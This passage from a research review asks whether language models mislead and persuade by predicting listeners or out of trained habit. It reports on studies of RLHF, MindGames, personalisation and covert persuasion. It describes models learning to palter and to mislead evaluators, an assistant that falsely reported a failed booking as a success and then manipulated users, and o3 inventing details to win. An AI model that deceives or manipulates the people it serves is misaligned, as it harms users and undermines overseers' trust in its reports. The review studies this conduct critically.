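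A card game in the same study gives better evidence of strategy. In one version, a card earned 10 points if it was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The player held a black, heart-shaped card with an H. If the H alone is enough, this card earns 10 points. If every 10-point card must be diamond-shaped, it earns 90. The researchers also swapped the payoffs, so that always reading the rule the same way would gain points in one version and lose them in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its reading to suit the payoff more than any other model, though far from every time. In one answer it set out both readings and chose the one worth 90 points.

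The study repeated this with an ambiguous tax law, and the larger models tended to choose the reading with the lower tax. But when asked what the government would prefer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the higher payment only 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 7%. Some models reasoned that high rates would discourage work or encourage avoidance, so their choice of the lower tax can't be counted as knowingly going against the government's wishes. The models behaved much as they had in the card game, and the difference showed only in their answers about what the government wanted.

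### How training on approval can mislead

A model can also learn to write misleading text without predicting what any reader will think. The usual method of training on human ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its rewards from a second model that has learned to predict the ratings. If raters sometimes approve of misleading answers because they don't notice the problem, training will favour such answers.

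Let $P_0(u \mid s)$ be the probability that the model writes $u$ in situation $s$ before this training, and let $A(u,s)$ be the average approval $u$ gets. Under a common version of RLHF, which penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, the ideal result is

$$P(u \mid s) \propto P_0(u \mid s)\,\exp\big(\lambda A(u,s)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a product lacks a feature the customer wants. The model starts with a 90% chance of saying so, which earns an approval of 0.3, and a 10% chance of an evasive but true reply, which earns 0.8. If $\lambda$ is 10, the chance of the evasive reply rises to 94%.

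Like the speakers trained on reference games, the model doesn't need to predict a listener when it writes, because training has already built the raters' average response into its parameters.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with the small open models of the time. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After RLHF based on general preferences between chatbot answers, evaluators accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. In a programming task, evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, up from 29.6%.

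Much of this was not paltering, because the models often invented their evidence. The programs were closer to paltering. They were hard to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test that evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The model need not have predicted what evaluators would check, because the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, and evaluators also tended to write simple tests.

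Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the story task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the story, so the model being trained could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and mainly dispute this evidence that standard training on annotators' ratings makes models mislead people.

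In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The question contains no false statement, but a user who didn't know about the failed booking would take it for friendly advice.

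Training produced these replies by reinforcing whichever random variations earned approval. Even so, when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Williams and colleagues contrast this with training on paid annotators' ratings, where the model usually has no information about the rater and can learn only what works on average.

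*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured paltering directly. In its shopping test, an assistant had access to a product's features, while the customer could see only the price. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed that it had the feature in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after training aimed at immediate satisfaction. The researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to the product having the feature, and concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

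Paltering, as labelled by another model, rose by 57.8% in this test. This figure is approximate because people who applied the same labels agreed only weakly with one another. Paltering also became more harmful. On the study's scale of how well customers' choices served them, the average loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

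Liang and colleagues also propose a Bullshit Index, which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between what a model believes and what it claims. A high value means the model's claims depend little on its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. A speaker who planned to mislead using only true statements would score low, since avoiding false statements requires keeping track of the truth. The index therefore can't identify planned paltering, and it doesn't measure whether the model predicted what the customer would conclude.

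Reasoning traces do little to show whether a model plans to mislead or does so out of habit. Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before answering, which it hadn't done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation, and often expressed a willingness to manipulate users for their own good. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. A model may first learn to give a misleading reply, and produce a plan that fits it only when asked to reason.

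### Separating prediction from habit

As in the reference games, replacing the listener can show whether a model is predicting the listener's inferences or following a habit, provided the new listener draws different inferences. Suppose experimenters train a model on approval from managers who usually take "some failed" to mean that other tests passed. They then introduce a manager from a company whose reports use "some failed" as a heading whenever anything has failed, and name every group of tests that failed.

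As before, all the tests have failed, and a manager will release the program if he is at least 60% sure that some passed. The model's goal is to get the program released using only true statements. The table shows how sure each manager would be that some tests passed. The figures for "some failed" come from the earlier calculations, and the others are invented.

| Statement | Usual manager | New manager |
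|---|---|---|
| "Some failed" | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "The login tests failed" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "All failed" | 0 | 0 |

A model that predicts the new manager's inference should switch to "The login tests failed", while one that writes "Some failed" out of habit should keep writing it even though it no longer misleads the manager. People can adjust in this way, as Franke and colleagues' participants did with the partner who always picked the opposite card.

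The new customs would have to be invented, so that no training text links them to particular phrases, and the model should get no approval during the test. As Williams and colleagues' 2% result shows, if the training had included even a few managers like the new one, the model could have learned a separate habit for them. A second group of trials should give the model the goal of informing the manager. It should then say "All failed" to both managers. If it still switched to the login tests for the new manager, it might only be copying the style of his old company.

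If the model doesn't switch, the experimenters should ask it what each manager would conclude. It may be able to predict the new manager's inference but not use that prediction, like the models in the loophole study that could identify what "some" meant but still gave only one.

How the model learns about the new manager also matters. If it sees a list of reports and what he concluded from each, it can match phrases to conclusions without considering why he drew them. If it learns only how people at his old company wrote reports, it has to work out that he expects the engineer to write the same way, and what he will therefore infer from her words, so choosing the right statement would require recursive listener modelling.

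## Persuading someone whose beliefs and goals are hidden

A model could predict the new manager's inferences only if it had learned how his old company wrote reports. Persuaders often lack such background information and have to find out what the other person believes and wants during the conversation. The ability to do this is one of the five capacities that planned manipulation draws on.

Most persuasion experiments can't test whether a persuader can find out what a listener believes and wants, because a persuader who never asks anything can still win with an argument that appeals to most people. Moore and colleagues designed their 2025 game, MindGames, so that such an argument would fail.

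### A game won with two facts

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose one particular proposal. The target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes. It chooses the proposal $p$ with the highest score:

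$$V(p) = \sum_a v(a)\,e(p,a)\,k(p,a)$$

Here $v(a)$ is 1 if the target likes attribute $a$, −1 if the target dislikes it and 0 if the target is indifferent. The effect $e(p,a)$ is 1, −1 or 0, and $k(p,a)$ is 1 if the target knows about that effect and 0 if it doesn't. If proposals tie, the target keeps the one it preferred first.

In an example from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the target likes all three attributes. The persuader wants proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The table marks the four facts the target lacks. The other five facts are invented to complete the example.

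| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust | Score at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Increases (unknown) | No effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect | Increases (unknown) | Increases (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Decreases (unknown) | Increases | No effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by disclosing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Disclosing only the fact about A isn't enough, because A and C would then tie and the target would stay with C. Disclosing everything also fails, because the target would learn about B's two advantages and choose B. Every game has this structure, so the persuader must choose which facts to disclose and which to withhold.

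In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and can win with a single message. In the other, this information is hidden and the persuader has to ask for it.

Guessing rarely works. Two of the nine facts are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. A persuader who disclosed $n$ facts at random, sometimes repeating one, would win with probability

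$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

There are $9^n$ equally likely sequences of $n$ disclosures, and $7^n$ of them avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting $6^n$ for each needed fact removes the sequences that lack it, and adding $5^n$ corrects for the sequences that lack both, which were subtracted twice. The probability of disclosing both needed facts and neither harmful one peaks at 7.5%, when $n$ is 6.

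In the first experiments, the target was a program. GPT-4o sorted each message by whether it disclosed a fact or asked a question, and the program replied from a script. It answered questions truthfully, offered no other information and ignored rhetoric. It took every fact at face value and drew no inferences from what the persuader left out. It was therefore closer to $L_0$ than $L_1$, and a persuader could score perfectly against it without recursive listener modelling.

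### Telling before asking

In the 2025 study, when the target's beliefs and goals were visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When the beliefs and goals were hidden, people won 29%. o1-preview won less often than people, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with one comparison implying a win rate of 18% and another 10%.

The 2026 study tested o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, in about 200 games of each version. The table compares o3 with the 124 people from the earlier study.

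| Persuader | Target's mind | Games won (%) | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Shown | 22 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| People | Hidden | 29 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3 | Shown | 65 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| o3 | Hidden | 6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

When the target's beliefs and goals were hidden, o3 did about as well as a persuader disclosing facts at random. It asked questions, but often too late. In one published game, it opened by telling the target, a bot, that its proposal would speed up development and raise public trust, both of which the bot disliked. o3 sent three messages before asking how the bot felt about these effects, and by then it couldn't take the facts back. A person who won another game began by asking which proposal the bot preferred and what it liked, and only then compared two of the proposals.

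People asked 3.4 questions a game even when the answers were on the screen, so some of their advantage may come from a habit of asking, which helps when the answers are hidden. But they asked nearly twice as many questions in the hidden version, as someone who noticed the missing information would. Their results also varied widely, from people who never won to people who won every game they played.

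### Persuading people

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In a role-play experiment with 152 participants, each target was given likes and dislikes to act on. In another experiment, with 79 participants, targets used their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. In that experiment, a persuader could also try to change what the target cared about.

| Experiment and persuader | Won, mind hidden (%) | Won, mind shown (%) | Questions, mind hidden | Facts, mind hidden |
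|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: people | 34 | 35 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Role-play: o3 | 51 | 66 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Real preferences: people | 37 | 54 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Real preferences: o3 | 43 | 94 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

o3 no longer did worse than people when the target's mind was hidden. It was ahead in both experiments, but not by a statistically significant amount. In the role-play it asked 0.4 questions a game when it needed the answers and 2.2 when it could already see them, which is the reverse of what a persuader who was looking for missing information would do.

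The researchers calculated how the bot would have responded to each conversation to test whether the persuaders had won by choosing the right facts. In the role-play with hidden minds, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person, so nearly all the successes must have had another cause.

One cause was that human targets were more accommodating. When two proposals scored equally, the bot kept its first choice, but a person could switch to the persuader's proposal. Giving in wasn't necessarily a mistake. In 19% of the role-play games, the target's choice served their assigned values better than the bot's choice would have, judged on all nine facts.

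Another likely cause is that o3 made up details. The game specifies only whether a proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect something. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 told the target that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, and that crews would avoid spawning seasons. The bot would have ignored these details, but the person chose o3's proposal.

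The results with people are less certain than those with the bot, because the researchers discarded the many games in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't match the target's values. In the role-play, this removed 182 of 366 completed games and left 43 for o3 in the hidden-minds condition. In the experiment with real preferences, it removed 224 of 370, and o3's 94% win rate is 17 wins in 18 games.

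Since targets made these choices before the conversation, o3's skill as a persuader can't have determined which games remained. But the remaining targets may have been unusually careful, and the samples are too small to measure o3's lead precisely. When the researchers restored the discarded role-play games, o3's lead with targets whose beliefs and goals were hidden was barely statistically significant before correction for multiple tests, and not significant after it. However, some of the restored targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start.

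The standard for success was also low. Moore and colleagues compared the results with 7.5%, the highest success rate random disclosure could achieve against the bot. But a person who chose again at random would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time, and human persuaders won 34% and 35% of the role-play games. A control group of targets who chose twice without a conversation would show how much of the human persuaders' success came from persuasion. o3's success rates of 51% and 66% are harder to attribute to chance.

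### What o3 lacked

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. They explain the results by distinguishing causal from associative theory of mind. A persuader with a causal theory of mind understands that beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and can work out how changing someone's belief would change their behaviour. A persuader with an associative theory of mind links cues about people to what they tend to do.

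Reasoning about someone's beliefs and relying on learned associations often lead to the same answer. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is away. A child can predict that she will look in the basket by reasoning that she still believes the marble is there, or by knowing that people usually look for things where they last saw them. According to Moore and colleagues, people have both kinds of understanding, while o3 may have only the associative kind. That would be enough for o3 to match a list of preferences to a list of facts, but not to notice what it still needed to learn about the target.

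The results more firmly support the narrower conclusion that o3 was good at working out which facts to share but bad at getting the information it needed to do so. Moore and colleagues accept this. When o3 was shown the target's beliefs and goals, it won 65% of games, which required finding the facts that would change the target's choice and holding back those that would change it again. A model that fully understood how beliefs cause choices would still fail in the same way if it started arguing before asking about the target's beliefs and goals.

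They also acknowledge several other explanations for o3's low score with hidden minds:

- **Weak planning or memory.** A persuader has to ask, remember the answers and then choose what to disclose. Each time o3 wrote a message, it had only the conversation so far to work from, so it may have lost a plan it had made earlier. This explanation remains open.
- **An uncooperative bot.** People usually volunteer what they want, and o3 learned from text written by people. The bot made the hidden version harder without affecting the other version much, so this could account for part of the drop. People faced the same bot and still won 29%, however.
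- **Errors in sorting messages.** A person checked 74 of the 9,088 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact. But GPT-4o sorted messages in both versions of the game, and o3 won 65% in one of them, so such errors probably explain little of the difference.

Telling o3 to disclose nothing until it knew the target's values would help separate these explanations. If o3 then did nearly as well as when it was shown the target's beliefs and goals, that would indicate that it doesn't usually ask about them but can use the answers. Moore and colleagues added a hint for earlier models but gave o3 only the standard prompt.

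### Newer models

o3 dates from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of MindGames with a 2026 model. The closest follow-up comes from Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, who tested whether models can produce beliefs through actions instead of words. A model received a goal, such as making one character believe that an object is in a room it has left, and could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about her marble, for example, it could let her see the marble in the basket, send her out and then move it.

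The researchers also asked the models what characters would believe after a series of events that achieved the same goal. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. A model passed the question version of a task only if it answered every question correctly.

| Model | Passed by answering questions (%) | Passed by acting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
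| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

Three of the models could usually say what a character would believe but were much worse at bringing that belief about. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and was the only model to do better than the human participants at acting. It got a question wrong in 102 tasks, but still succeeded by acting in 74 of them. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, and they don't rule out that the model used shortcuts. GPT-5's success varied more from one setting to another than people's did.

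In GPT-5's task, the characters always went where the model sent them, and it never had to find out what they knew or wanted. That makes the task closer to the version of MindGames that o3 was already good at, so GPT-5's score doesn't show that it would have beaten o3 when the other player's beliefs and goals were hidden.

Other evidence suggests that models can develop the missing skills. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether 28 models could choose actions based on what another agent knew. Without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but some newer ones succeeded. The successful models did worse when the agent's knowledge changed more often, but not when the story contained more irrelevant events, as one would expect if they were tracking what the agent knew.

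Developers may also be able to train a model to ask first. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), researchers used estimates of a simulated listener's beliefs to reward a persuader during a conversation. The persuader learned to diagnose the listener before acting and outperformed models rewarded only for success. It also worked on simulated listeners absent from its training, though people may respond differently.

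### How much personal tailoring adds

If a persuader needed an accurate picture of each individual, information about that individual should make the persuader much more effective. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such information in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

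In some conditions, the researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, they used such details, along with facts like age and party, to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalisation increased the effect by only 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

Telling the model to provide facts and evidence helped more, raising the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate.

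The 0.43 points measure the benefit of a profile, not of paying attention to the person, because a model without a profile could still read and respond to the person's replies. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, possibly because the model answered people's objections or had more time to make its case.

Predicting the listener's reaction also helped in one experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies. This added 2.32 points for two Llama models, but much less for models that their developers had already trained extensively. The method resembles the simulated listener in the Wavelength game, but the second model based its predictions on how earlier participants had reacted,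 and the persuader didn't need to understand why a person held a view.

A later study complicates the finding about facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people supporting its side by 17.4 percentage points without an instruction to use information and by 20.3 with one. The same instruction reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

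Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people's views shifted. Asking about the person's situation and responding to their claims were both associated with larger shifts. This doesn't prove that tailoring caused the shifts, because people already open to the argument may have said more about themselves, giving the model more to respond to.

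Smaller studies disagree about whether tailoring a message to the listener makes it more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite one in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario, and the most persuasive version used a neutral tone and did not mention the person's interests. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that correctly personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two experiments, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader with a poor picture of its listener may therefore do better with a generic message.

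These studies don't suggest that a model needs to understand someone to change their mind. It doesn't need to be right about the subject either: GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to, and o3 persuaded people with details it had invented. If a model fails MindGames when the other person's beliefs and goals are hidden, that is only weak evidence that it couldn't do much harm, because an argument can persuade many people without being tailored to any of them.

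### Persuasion in everyday use

A stronger reason for reassurance is that a chatbot rarely gets to make its case. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

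Part of the reason was that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations with the people it was trying to influence, and 40% of those people never encountered the subject. Even after Velez and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect was only 0.068. When the subject did come up, the sentences that named basic income typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People exposed to covert persuasion were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

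Predicting a user's reactions might matter more for covert persuasion than for open argument. A covert persuader has to judge when a subject will seem natural, how much it can say before the user becomes suspicious, and which users are worth the risk. The chatbot had a fixed instruction to mention basic income at most once in a relevant session, so the experiment can't show how much better a model would have done by predicting each user's reactions.
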